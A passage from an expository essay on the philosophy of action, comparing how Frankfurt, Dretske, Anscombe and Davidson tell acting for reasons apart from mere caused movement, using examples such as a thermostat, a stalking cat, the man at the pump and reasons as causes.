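# Acting for reasons and being caused to behave: commitment as a criterion of agency

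## Being moved, pursuing a goal and acting for a reason

The philosophy of action studies what it is for a person to do something, as opposed to having something happen to her. Its best-known question comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953): when a person raises her arm, what is left if we subtract the fact that her arm goes up from the fact that she raises it? The question suggests that something must be left, because arms also go up when nobody raises them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whose arm rises because someone tickles him.

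Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all held that an action is a bodily movement with the right sort of cause, such as a desire or an act of will. Modern versions of this view usually say the cause is an intention. A number of philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe, think it is a mistake to treat an action as a bodily movement plus a mental ingredient. For them, raising an arm can't be divided into the arm's rising and something mental added to it, just as a purchase can't be divided into coins changing hands and some further event behind it.

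Whether something acts is a separate question from whether it acts for reasons. A spider, for example, might act but not for reasons. To explain what makes something an action, philosophers have appealed to the agent's knowledge of what she is doing, the causes of her movements, her unity as an agent and her sensitivity to reasons. Robert Brandom appeals to commitment. On his view, to act is to become answerable for a course of action, so that others may ask the agent to justify it. Assessing these proposals fairly requires first separating three contrasts.

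### Three contrasts

Wittgenstein's question relies on a contrast between happening and doing, but the verb "do" is a poor guide to that contrast. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* observes that people who cough, blink or thrash about in seizures do these things in a thin sense, yet remain passive. Fire is active with respect to the log it burns, but it does not act in the way a cat does.

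Wanting a movement and bringing it about do not make it an action either. Suppose a woman's left arm is paralysed and she pushes it along a path with her right. Both arms move as she wants, but she moves only the right one directly. The left arm's movement is an effect of her action, like the light coming on after she flips a switch. "Directly" is hard to define here. Alfred Mele proposed that the intention must trigger and sustain the action without producing another action in between. But an arm moves because muscles contract, and if contracting those muscles also counts as something the agent does, every ordinary arm movement has another action in between and fails the test.

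Doing something is also different from doing it intentionally. When someone's fingers idly work a sweet wrapper loose without her noticing, the movement has a goal, but it would be odd to say that she intended it. A single action can also be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. A woman who intentionally opens her umbrella may unintentionally block the view of a man behind her, whom she hasn't noticed. An intentional action is therefore one that the agent intended under at least one description. Donald Davidson held that every action meets this condition. If he was right, a creature with no intentions never acts, however much it moves. Much of what follows depends on whether we accept his view.

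The remaining contrast is between having a reason to do something and doing it for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), someone vacuums the house early in the morning. She has no time to do it later, and the noise will also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may know both facts but act on only one. Davidson used cases like this to argue that the reason for which a person acts must be a cause of what she does.

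The three contrasts do not all divide behaviour in the same place. A man who badly needs a waiter's attention sneezes, and the waiter turns round. The man had an excellent reason to make a noise, but the sneeze merely happened. Someone who shouts at a jammed printer shouts intentionally, but may see no value in doing so. Philosophers disagree about whether the shouter has some reason after all, but the case at least makes it an open question whether every intentional action is done for a reason.

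### Five cases

Five cases will serve as a common test for the theories:

- A pupil dilates as the light fades.
- A thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools.
- A spider walks across a table.
- A cat stalks a bird.
- A person feels rain and opens an umbrella.

Almost everyone agrees that the person with the umbrella acts for a reason, and that the pupil's dilation is not something its owner does. Yet all five cases show goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that changes with conditions so that a certain result tends to come about. When someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat keeps the heating on for longer, and when the bird moves, the cat changes course. So pursuing a goal, in this undemanding sense, cannot be what distinguishes the person with the umbrella from the pupil.

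The earlier *Action* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks behaviour in four levels, from lowest to highest: unconscious or involuntary behaviour, purposeful activity such as a spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious human beings. Frankfurt tied the highest level to acting on a desire with which one identifies. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle similarly treats intentional human action as the exercise of reason and sets it apart from what other animals do. Not everyone ranks deliberate, reasoned action highest. On one reading of the *Zhuangzi*, a classical Chinese text, Butcher Ding carves so well because he has stopped thinking about carving. Most of the argument in the Western literature concerns the middle levels, where the spider and the cat belong, and two accounts of those levels have been especially influential.

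### Frankfurt on guidance

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt opened "The Problem of Action" (1978) with the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. He was criticizing causal theories, which hold that a movement is an action if and only if it has the right prior history. Frankfurt thought these theories were wrong to focus on prior history, because a person who is acting is in touch with her movements while she makes them, whatever happened beforehand. His criterion, which Di Nucci quotes in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), is "whether or not the movements as they occur are under the person's guidance".

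Frankfurt approached guidance through the broader notion of purposive behaviour, which must meet two conditions. It must be open to adjustments that compensate for whatever would throw it off course, and whatever explains the disturbance must not also explain the adjustment. A stream flows round a boulder, but it fails the second condition because the gravity and water pressure that brought it to the boulder also carry it past. When a gust pushes a walker sideways, she leans back into the wind. Her behaviour meets the condition because her sense of balance, a mechanism separate from the gust, explains the lean.

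The pupil's widening is purposive by this definition, since it compensates for fading light. Frankfurt held that an action is a purposive movement that the agent guides. He denied that the pupil's widening is an action, because the mechanism that guides it is not the person.

Guiding a movement need not involve any actual steering. In Frankfurt's example, a car coasts downhill under gravity alone, and its driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car still moves under his guidance, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so more or less effectively. A sleeping driver in an identical car on an identical descent guides nothing, even though the car moves in exactly the same way, because he would not have corrected it if it had begun to drift. Di Nucci points out that treating guidance as a readiness to correct avoids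 circularity. If controlling a movement were itself something the driver had to do, the account would explain action by means of a further action.

Frankfurt then compared a spider that makes its legs move by walking with one whose legs merely move because a boy has tied strings to them and works them in the same pattern. According to the teaching slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, he argues that the contrast between action and mere happening is the same for spiders as for us. Since spiders neither form intentions nor deliberate, he concludes that intention cannot explain the contrast in their case, and so cannot explain it in ours.

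Frankfurt's argument is valid, but one can question its premise that the contrast is the same for spiders and people. A follower of Davidson can reply that the distinction between a spider's walking and its being dragged differs from the one between a person's acting and her being pushed, even though they look alike from outside. Frankfurt offers an appealing thought more than a proof. Even if he is right, his argument would show only that a creature can act without intentions. Acting intentionally, or for a reason, could still require something spiders lack.

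A more serious worry concerns the word "agent". Frankfurt says precisely what makes behaviour purposive, but much less about what makes the guidance the creature's own rather than that of a mechanism inside it. The thermostat, for example, compensates for the open window, and what explains the draught does not explain the extra heating. If it still does not act, that must be because there is no agent there to do the guiding, but an account of action was meant to help settle which things are agents. Di Nucci suggests filling the gap either with the notion of control that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed for moral responsibility or with an account of abilities as dispositions. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) takes a less optimistic view. It criticises the recent theories that extend guidance to passive, automatic and habitual actions, and recommends returning to another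 of Frankfurt's claims, that actions and mere movements differ inherently. It treats Anscombe as the better guide to that difference.

Causal theorists have adopted Frankfurt's point about guidance. Kieran Setiya, for one, holds that when an agent acts intentionally, her desire starts the movement and continues to guide it towards what she desires. Guidance by itself therefore does not refute the view that mental states cause actions, but it is a problem for any version that considers only how the movement began.

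### Dretske on what an inner state is for

Knowing that a creature guides its movements does not settle whether it moves because of how things seem to it or only because a mechanism in it has been triggered. Fred Dretske took up this problem in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and illustrated it with a soprano who sings a plea on a high note and shatters a glass. The meaning of her words has no effect on the glass, which would have shattered even if she had sung nonsense.

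When a woman feels rain and opens her umbrella, a state of her brain carries the content that it is raining and sets off the nerve signals that move her hand. But that state may work through its physical properties alone, just as a soprano's high note can shatter glass whatever her words mean. If so, the woman does not really open the umbrella because she thinks it is raining. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* identifies two demands that Dretske placed on a solution. The meaning of the inner state must itself help to explain the behaviour, and it must do so as a cause.

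His solution depends on separating two kinds of cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defined triggering causes as the events or conditions that precede an effect and are regularly followed by it. Structuring causes are the events that make a triggering cause produce the effect it does. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes. Similarly, a drop in temperature triggers a thermostat, which switches on the heating rather than opening the garage door because somebody wired it to the heating.

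When we ask why a person or an animal does something, Dretske thought, we often already know the trigger. We want to know why an inner state of that kind leads to that movement. His answer goes through learning, in a few steps:

1. An animal has an inner state that indicates some condition in the world, in the sense that the state reliably occurs when the condition holds. Say that a state in a young cat's brain occurs when there is a bird in the hedge.
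2. At first the state has no settled effect on what the cat does. Sometimes the cat charges, and sometimes it crouches and creeps.
3. Creeping when there is a bird in the hedge pays off, and creeping at other times does not. The reward strengthens the link between that inner state and creeping.
4. The link therefore exists because the state indicates a bird. Had it indicated falling leaves, creeping would have brought no reward and the link would never have formed.

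The fact that the state indicates birds has become a structuring cause of the cat's behaviour. The state has also acquired the function of indicating birds, so it can now be wrong, as when a sparrow-shaped rag sends the cat into a crouch. Dretske took this to be the beginning of belief. A nerve signal still triggers each crouch, but the meaning of the state helps to explain why that signal leads to crouching, whereas the meaning of the soprano's words does not help to explain why the glass shatters.

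Learning differs from design and evolution, which also select things for what they indicate, because only in learning does the meaning of an individual's state reshape that same individual. An engineer connected the metal strip in an old thermostat to the heating because the strip bends with temperature. That indication had its effect through the engineer's beliefs and purposes, so it explains why she wired the device as she did, but the thermostat has no reasons of its own. With the pupil, evolution takes the engineer's place. Ancestors whose pupils widened in the dark presumably did better than those whose pupils did not, which explains why such creatures are now common. Dretske held that this does not explain why a particular animal's pupil widens, because the animal inherited its wiring and nothing its own inner states indicated helped put that wiring there.

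If the spider's walking is wholly innate, Frankfurt can still count it as action, since the spider guides its legs, but Dretske would have to say that no reason of the spider's explains it. These verdicts are compatible, because whether the spider acts is a separate question from whether it acts for reasons. The cat's stalking meets both criteria, so far as it is learned.

Critics have objected most to the role Dretske gives history. If an exact physical duplicate of the cat came into being by accident this afternoon, it would crouch at the same hedge in the same way, but on his account it would have no reason for crouching, because it had learned nothing. Many readers cannot accept that result, though Dretske could. His line between learning and evolution is also open to dispute. Ruth Millikan, who developed a rival theory of content, holds that evolutionary selection can give inner states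 their meaning, and on a view like hers innate behaviour can involve representations as genuine as learned ones. Dretske's narrower claim seems to survive this objection, since he was asking what explains an individual's behaviour and not only what its states are about. It is less clear how much that difference should matter in deciding who has reasons.

### Kinds of reasons

So far, this report has used "reason" in three senses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent acted. An explanatory reason is whatever explains why the agent acted, whether or not it favoured the act or entered her thoughts.

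The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Shakespeare's Othello to distinguish normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. She is not, so even someone who thought infidelity could justify murder would find no normative reason here. Othello's motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, since that is what he broods on and would cite if asked. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she has been unfaithful. When the agent is not mistaken, the three kinds of reason are much closer. For example, the fact that it is raining favours a woman's opening her umbrella, and it is also what she has in mind as she opens it.

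Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a motivating reason is. Davidson took it to be a pair of mental states, a belief and some favourable attitude such as a desire. Most philosophers have since moved away from that view, partly because people rarely think about their own minds when they deliberate. Othello, for example, asks himself what Desdemona has done, not what he believes. Jonathan Dancy added that it must be possible to act for a good reason, so a motivating reason has to be the kind of thing that could also favour the act. That it is raining could favour an act, but a state of someone's mind generally could not. However, if motivating reasons are facts, Othello had none, because Desdemona was not unfaithful. Some philosophers accept this and say that he had only an apparent reason. Others say that his reason was a false proposition. The disagreement is partly about words,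 but it is also about whether a reason is essentially something that justifies and explains, or something from which an agent can reason.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent who acts for a reason must take the consideration to count in favour of what she does. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a brute disposition to turn on radios, who sees nothing good about having them on, not even the music or the news. His behaviour is regular and aims at a result, but it seems wrong to say that he turns them on for a reason. Many philosophers conclude that acting for a reason requires seeing something good in the action. Others object that animals and small children seem to act for reasons without being able to represent anything as good or as a reason. This disagreement matters for Dretske's cat, which crouches because of what its inner state means. His theory does not settle whether the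 cat also crouches in the light of a consideration, as the woman opens her umbrella in the light of the rain.

### Why causes do not crowd out reasons

Tracing the signals from the woman's brain to her hand does not show that her reason played no part in the movement. Some took Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s to show that neural processes produce our movements and that our intentions have no effect on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that radical conclusion is now widely held to rest on faulty conceptual and empirical grounds. A more general argument against it does not depend on the results of any experiment.

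An explanation that cites a cause competes with one that cites a reason only if both explain the same thing. On Dretske's account, they explain different parts of one causal process. The nerve signal triggers the movement, and what the woman has learned about rain and umbrellas explains why that signal leads to that movement. *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010) describes his starting point as the thesis, usually credited to Davidson, that reasons rationalise behaviour by causing it. On that thesis, reason explanations are one kind of causal explanation, so finding a cause could hardly count against there being a reason.

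Opponents of the thesis do not need to deny that actions have causes either. Di Nucci rejects the idea that being caused by beliefs and desires makes a movement an action, but he says that actions may have causes and that guidance itself may consist of causal mechanisms. Other critics hold that a reason explanation cites the agent's goal and that no causal explanation can replace it. They too can accept a full physiological account of her muscle movements, which have causes on any view, because their dispute is about what makes something her reason.

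It would count against the woman's having acted for a reason if her inner state had caused her movement regardless of what that state was about. Suppose that the brain state which registers rain set off a spasm that opened the umbrella, and that it would have done the same had it registered birdsong. The rain would still favour opening the umbrella, but its being a reason to do so would have played no part in the movement, just as the meaning of the soprano's words played no part in breaking the glass.

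## Anscombe's question "Why?" and the agent's own knowledge

Frankfurt and Dretske looked for what is going on in a creature when it acts, whereas Elizabeth Anscombe started from a question that people ask one another. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. If a friend asks a woman why she is opening her umbrella, "It's raining" gives a reason for acting, but if a doctor asks why her eyelid keeps twitching, "I haven't been sleeping" does not.

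The definition may be circular, because we may need to understand intentional action before we can understand what a reason for acting is. Anscombe saw this risk and, rather than defining the special sense of "Why?" outright, listed the replies with which a person can truthfully reject the question.

### Replies that refuse the question

There are three such replies:

- "I was not aware I was doing that."
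- "It was involuntary."
- A reply that gives only evidence that the thing would happen, or only a cause of it, including a mental cause.

Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, illustrates the first with someone who sprays his lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. If a neighbour asks why he is spraying his lawn, he has an answer, but if the neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer on it, he can only reply, "This is grass killer!?" Like the woman whose umbrella blocked a man's view, he acts intentionally under only one of the two descriptions. His reason also applies under that description, since it would be odd to say that he put grass killer on the lawn to get rid of the weeds.

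The second reply is harder to use, because anyone who understands "involuntary" already has some grasp of the notion Anscombe was trying to explain. She found one class of involuntary movements that she could describe without assuming that notion. An example is the jerk that people's whole bodies sometimes give as they fall asleep. They know without looking that their body has jerked, but they have no such immediate knowledge of the cause.

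The third reply separates intentions from predictions. Suppose a woman says she will go for a run. She is predicting her own behaviour if she offers "I always do when I'm anxious" as evidence, and expressing an intention if she says the fresh air will do her good.

Someone who says "For no particular reason" is still answering the question "Why?" Singh cites Anscombe's comparison with asking how much money someone has in his pocket, where "None" is a perfectly good answer. A man who idly draws circles on a napkin, knowing that he is doing so, may have nothing to say about why, yet he draws them intentionally. So acting intentionally differs from acting for a reason. Singh takes the first to be necessary but not sufficient for the second, though he notes that some of Michael Thompson's remarks suggest a reading on which the two always go together.

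A person can give this answer only so often. If someone hunted out every green book in his house, spread them carefully over the roof and said he had no particular reason, we would not understand him. Anscombe also argued that although a single action can lack a reason, if nobody ever gave any other answer, the question "Why?" would not exist and neither would intentional action.

### Reasons and mental causes

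People often answer "Why?" by naming something that moved them, and it can be hard to tell whether they have named a reason. Anscombe's examples include a man who marches up and down because martial music excites him and a man who jumps at a face in the window. Alvarez, in *Agents, Actions and Reasons*, compares these men with someone who jumps to reach a book on a shelf. The music and the face are mental causes, which are what people would mention if asked what they saw, heard or felt that led to what they did. The man at the window knows at once what made him jump, without observing himself, so immediate knowledge of why one moved is not enough to make the explanation a reason.

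A past event can be a reason for acting, so we also can't distinguish reasons from causes by saying that causes lie in the past and reasons in the future. For example, someone might give "He killed my brother" as his reason for killing a man. According to Anscombe, revenge differs from a mental cause because it involves ideas of good and harm. The avenger thinks of the earlier event as bad and of his own act as doing harm in return, whereas the man who marches to the music need not think of the band in those terms. Someone who cites another motive, such as friendship, is asking us to see the action in a certain light.

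Singh concludes that, for Anscombe, reasons are not causes of any sort. They make sense of an action from the agent's point of view. Making sense of an action in this way does not give its cause, contrary to what Davidson held.

Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, disputes the usual reading of Anscombe. He imagines two people who come to a crossroads and turn left on seeing a signpost. One understands signs. The other comes from a place without them and sees only a pointed plank, which somehow makes him decide to go left. Only the first follows the sign, and Browne thinks we can draw this distinction without claiming that a reason can never be a cause. He also thinks Anscombe never made such a strict claim.

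Some of what Anscombe wrote supports him. She admitted that the distinction between reasons and causes is not always sharp, as when someone says, "I put it down because he told me to." If the speaker dropped the thing at a sudden shout, the order looks like a cause. If the speaker considered who was giving the order and decided to obey, it looks like a reason. Anscombe is therefore unlikely to have wanted every answer to fall cleanly on one side. This does not show that reasons are causes, since two things can be different even if the boundary between them is blurred.

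### The man at the pump

One person can truly be said to be doing a great many things at once, and Anscombe invented a case to find out which of them are intentional. A man is pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. Somebody has poisoned the source. The people in the house are the leaders of a murderous regime, and the man at the pump knows about the poison and means to kill them. Four descriptions of what he is doing form a series:

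1. He is moving his arm up and down.
2. He is operating the pump.
3. He is replenishing the water supply.
4. He is poisoning the inhabitants.

Each description after the first answers the question "Why?" about the one before it. He is moving his arm because he is operating the pump, he is operating the pump because he is filling the tank, and he is filling the tank because he is poisoning the people who drink from it.

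Anscombe held that the man at the pump performs one action with four descriptions. After moving his arm, he does not have to do anything further to operate the pump. Moving his arm is operating the pump, given that his hand is on the handle, and it is also poisoning the inhabitants, given what is in the water and where the pipe leads.

The series also shows the means and ends in what he does. Asking "Why?" leads from moving his arm to poisoning them, and each answer gives the end that the previous action serves. Asking "How?" leads back, since he is poisoning them by filling their tank and filling it by working the pump. Someone planning the murder would reason in this second direction, from what he wants to a movement he can make now. But the man need not have gone through this reasoning. Anscombe said that an account of practical reasoning describes an order, not a psychological process.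 The woman with the umbrella moves her hand to open it and opens it to stay dry, even if she has not thought about it.

We can go on asking "Why?" after the fourth description. The man may answer that he hopes better rulers will take over, but he is not yet installing them, so his answer gives a further intention with which he acts and no longer describes what he is now doing. The questions end when he says what is desirable about what he wants. If somebody says he wants a saucer of mud, we can ask what for, and if he has no further purpose, we can ask what is good about having it.

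Many other descriptions are true of the man at the pump but do not belong in the series. For example, his arm casts a shadow on the rockery and the pump clicks out a rhythm, and he may not have noticed either. Even if he knows that a description is true, he may not be acting intentionally under that description. Suppose a different man knows about the poison but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." If he is telling the truth, he fills the tank intentionally but does not poison the household intentionally, because the poisoning is neither his end nor a means to it. We may still blame him, since he knew what would happen and could have stopped.

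He cannot make it true that he is just doing his job merely by saying so, even to himself. If he had put the poison in the water, or had kept pumping long after the tank was full enough for his employer, we could not accept that claim. An agent's answer has special authority, but it has to fit the rest of what he does.

### Two shopping lists

People can usually say what they are doing without looking to find out. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces this idea to Wittgenstein's example of knowing how one's limbs are arranged. In a dark room, a person can tell that her knee is bent without feeling for it. Anscombe extended the idea to intentional actions, including what people do to things outside their bodies.

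The extension is surprising, because a tank can fail to fill without the man at the pump noticing. Anscombe nevertheless held that he knows without observation that he is filling the tank, which is something going on in the world. She rejected the view that he knows only his intention in this way and has to observe everything else.

To show how such knowledge could differ from observation, she described a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Both lists might read "butter, bread, bacon". Suppose the man actually came home with margarine instead of butter. The detective's record is then wrong, and he can correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine". The man's mistake is in what he did, and he can hardly put it right by making the same change to his own list.

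An agent's knowledge of what he is doing resembles the shopper's list. Anscombe called it practical knowledge and, borrowing a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, described it as "the cause of what it understands". Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, takes this to mean at least that an intentional action depends for its reality on the agent's conception of it. It does not mean that a thought sets the arm moving. For example, a man handing money across a counter may be paying his gas bill. The movement of the money alone does not make his action a bill payment, and he knows he is paying the bill without having to watch his hands.

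The comparison between the two lists explains whether to correct the thought or the action when they disagree, but it does not show that the agent has knowledge whenever they agree. Anscombe (1981), in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, observes that what people intend may not happen, as in a slip of the pen. The shopper who reaches for the margarine by mistake may sincerely say, "I'm buying butter." The mistake is in his performance, but what he says is still false, so he cannot know it. Anscombe raises the same problem in *Intention*, where she asks how a man who directs a project he cannot see can know what is being done if his workers are not carrying out his orders.

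### Davidson's carbon copier

Davidson exploited this gap in his essay "Agency" (1971). A man presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten carbon copies. He doubts that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, but it is, so he is making ten copies. Davidson held that the man may be making them intentionally even though he knows only that he is trying to. If Davidson is right, people can do something intentionally without practical knowledge of it.

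Michael Thompson's reply on Anscombe's behalf depends on the difference between doing something and having done it. A woman can know that she is crossing a road even though a bus may stop her before she reaches the other side. An ordinary clerk who needs ten copies will check the stack, and if the tenth sheet is blank, he will write it out again. He knows throughout that he is making ten copies, though he does not know whether his first attempt will be enough.

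This works well for the clerk but less well if he has only one attempt and no chance to check. Thompson would then say making the ten copies is more like winning a lottery, which the winner hoped to do but did not do intentionally. The comparison seems too harsh. A basketball player who makes a third of her long shots does not know, as the ball leaves her hand, that she is scoring, but when it goes in we readily say she scored intentionally. Unlike the lottery winner, she has a skill that explains her success.

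Another reply is Kieran Setiya's suggestion that a person who acts intentionally need not know everything she is intentionally doing, provided she does it by doing something else of which she has the right sort of awareness. The copier knows that he is writing and pressing hard, and he makes the copies by pressing hard. This deals with the one-attempt case but gives up the claim that agents know what they are doing under every description under which it is intentional, which does seem too strong.

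The copier is a smaller problem for the "Why?" question. If we ask him why he is making ten copies, he might say, "Am I? Good, the committee has ten members." He does not know that he is succeeding, but unlike the man with the grass killer, he does not refuse the question, because he is trying to make ten copies. The first refusal therefore works better if it covers only people who do not have the description in mind at all, rather than everyone who doubts that it is true.

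### Cats, birds and intentions without words

Anscombe says near the start of her book that animals can have intentions, even though a criterion that relies on replies might seem to exclude them. She adds that animals cannot express their intentions, correcting Wittgenstein, who had offered a cat stalking a bird as an example of the "natural expression of an intention". Aucouturier (2021), in *Emotions, intentions and their expressions*, takes her point to be that having an intention is different from expressing one. A scream can express pain without any convention, but expressing an intention means describing something that one is going to do, which requires language or conventional signs.

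Anscombe returned to the cat towards the end of the book, pointing out that we describe it much as we describe the man at the pump. It is crouching and slinking along, and in doing so it is stalking a bird. If someone asks why it is slinking like that, we say that it is after the bird and add, "see, its eye is fixed on it". So a wider description of the cat's behaviour gives its aim, and the cat perceives its target. We can ask "Why?" about the cat and answer correctly, although the cat cannot.

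*See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (Richter, 2020) quotes at length a later essay in which Anscombe describes a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed. Someone has smeared the twig with bird-lime, a sticky substance for trapping birds. The bird lands on the twig intentionally but in the lime unintentionally, and Anscombe says that its lack of language has no bearing on this. So on her view, an animal can act intentionally even though it cannot answer "Why?"

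It is less clear how we know which descriptions to use for an animal that cannot correct us. Gustafsson (2012), in *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, treats the difference between the intentions animals show and those people put into words as substantial. In later work, which Richter discusses, Gustafsson argues that we rely on what is good for that kind of animal, since otherwise we would just be projecting our own ideas onto it. Richter replies that anyone can see that a dog is trying to eat chocolate, which can poison dogs, without knowing whether chocolate is good for them. Richter's view is closer to Anscombe's remark about the cat's eye, though we can tell less by looking when an animal's body and senses are very unlike ours.

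Anscombe said that an agent's practical knowledge, his knowledge of what he is doing, gives the descriptions under which he carries out an intention. If only speakers have such knowledge, it is hard to see how a cat could act intentionally in the same sense as a person. Marcus therefore argues that the cat has practical knowledge too. It slinks instead of scrambling because it is stalking, and he thinks it could not adapt its movements to its aim in this way unless it knew what it was doing. But it cannot judge which aims are worth pursuing, or form an intention and put off acting on it.

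Marcus is right that the cat's aim shapes its movements, but it is not obvious that the cat must know that it is stalking. Wanting the bird and knowing where it is may be enough. In her passage about the cat, Anscombe mentions that the cat perceives the bird and says that it cannot express any knowledge of its own action, but she does not say outright whether it has such knowledge.

### Whether the question is a test

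A thermostat keeps a room warm by closing a circuit, so its behaviour also has a wider description that mentions a result. The pupil likewise lets in more light by widening. Marcus makes this point about the right ventricle of the heart, which contracts in order to pump blood to the lungs, though nobody supposes that it intends to. The cat differs because it perceives things and acts in light of what it perceives. For animals, then, perception must largely take the place of a person's reply to "Why?" in identifying intentional action. But Anscombe says little about what makes a cat's seeing a bird different in kind from a metal strip's bending in the cold.

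A creature's reply to "Why?" is an unreliable test of whether it acts intentionally. The test would miss the cat, which acts intentionally but gives no reply. It would also wrongly count a man who opened an umbrella indoors because a hypnotist told him to, if he explained that he was checking it for holes. His answer has the right form, but it is not why he opened the umbrella.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, Anscombe thought an action is intentional when a certain form of explanation applies to it, and her task was to isolate that form. She denied that an intentional action has some extra feature, present at the time, that an unintentional one lacks. The explanation of an action can be true whether or not the agent can give it. A person's sincere answer is very good evidence of why they acted, since people usually know what they are doing, but other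 evidence can outweigh it.

This makes the account harder to apply to an unfamiliar creature, since we have to decide whether an explanation of that form is true of it before we can say that it acts intentionally. The account still suggests what to look for. If a spider is crossing the table towards a fly, we can move the fly and see whether the spider changes course, or hide the fly and see whether the spider gives up. These trials would give some evidence about whether the spider walks in order to reach the fly, but they would not show whether it treats the fly's presence as a reason.

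O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls Anscombe's approach strikingly social, and Brandom later made answerability to others part of what it is to act. But an answer of the right form may not be the true one. The woman vacuuming early in the morning may cite her lack of time when she really wants to annoy her neighbour. Something must make one explanation true and the other false, and Davidson thought it was a cause.

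## Davidson's account of reasons as causes

When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers believed that a reason for acting could not be a cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On their view, this sentence explains Gilbert's kneeling without citing his decision as a cause of it. Davidson did more than anyone else to overturn that consensus. Causalism, the view that explaining an action by a reason is one way of explaining it by a cause, has since become the dominant position in the philosophy of action.

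### The primary reason

Davidson set two conditions on acting for a reason:

1. The agent has a pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and she believes that what she is doing, under some description, is an action of that kind. Davidson called this pair of states the primary reason.
2. The primary reason causes the action.

"Pro-attitude" is a deliberately broad term that covers desires, passing urges, moral convictions and a sense of duty. The woman with the umbrella has a pro-attitude towards staying dry and believes that opening her umbrella is a way to stay dry. If someone asks why she is opening it, she will probably mention only the rain or only her wish to stay dry, and leave the listener to infer the rest.

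Davidson included the words "under some description" because he held, like Anscombe, that one action can have several descriptions. In his example, a man flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar. The man has a primary reason for flipping the switch but none for alerting the burglar, so he does the first intentionally and the second unintentionally. Alerting the burglar is still his action, because the same event is intentional under the description "flipping the switch". Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

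Davidson's opponents could have accepted much of the first condition, but they disagreed with him over the second. A. I. Melden, one of his main targets, thought that citing a motive describes an action more fully and so helps us understand it. Davidson agreed that a reason shows what there was to be said for the action from the agent's point of view.

### The argument from "because"

The woman who vacuums early in the morning has two primary reasons, one concerning her lack of time later and the other her inconsiderate neighbour. Suppose she is in fact acting only to annoy him. Both pairs of states meet the first condition, and both make vacuuming look sensible from where she stands, but it is false that she is vacuuming because she will have no time later. Davidson's argument runs as follows:

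1. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason.
2. So when we say that she did it because of a certain reason, we claim more than that she had the reason and did what it favoured.
3. The best account of this further claim is that the reason caused her to do it.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The third is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how good the rival explanations are. Philosophers call the demand for a rival "Davidson's Challenge". Anyone who denies that reasons are causes must explain what else distinguishes the reason the agent acted on from one she had but did not act on.

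Some philosophers who hold that reason explanations cite goals and not causes have answered Davidson by asking what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon, in which Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had been unhealthy, her reason is health.

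That is a good test, but passing it doesn't seem to be what her having that reason consists in. Suppose the woman would have vacuumed even if the neighbour had been away, because her wish for a clean house would then have moved her. With him at home, she could still have done it only to annoy him. We would also like to know why the claims about Mary are true, and the natural answer is that her concern for her health moves her. A causalist will say that this is just what it is for the concern to be a cause.

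### Must causes be separate from their effects and fall under laws?

Davidson also had to deal with arguments that reasons can't be causes. Melden's argument relied on David Hume's view that a cause and its effect must be logically independent. A driver does not count as intentionally signalling a turn unless he intends to signal. Since the two are logically connected, Melden concluded that the intention could not cause the signalling.

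Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, not between the events themselves. A patch of red skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun's rays and the burn are distinct. Annette Baier had exposed similar problems with the argument a year earlier.

Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, accepts this reply but raises a related point from Bede Rundle. A man at dinner passes the salt when his neighbour asks for it. Our only reason for saying that he wanted to oblige her is that he passed it, so the desire seems to be a way of describing what he did rather than a separate cause of it. Schroeder allows that the desire could be a cause if we could identify it independently, as we could if the man had been anxious all evening to please her because he hoped to borrow money. Davidson might answer that people often infer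 a cause from its effect alone, but it is still not obvious that every polite gesture has a separate desire behind it.

The other argument was that causes require laws, and no law connects wanting to stay dry with opening umbrellas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* quotes one of Davidson's examples of the rough generalizations we have instead: someone who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides this one. We can tell in advance whether the conditions of a law about falling bodies hold, but we often find out which desire was stronger only by seeing what the person does.

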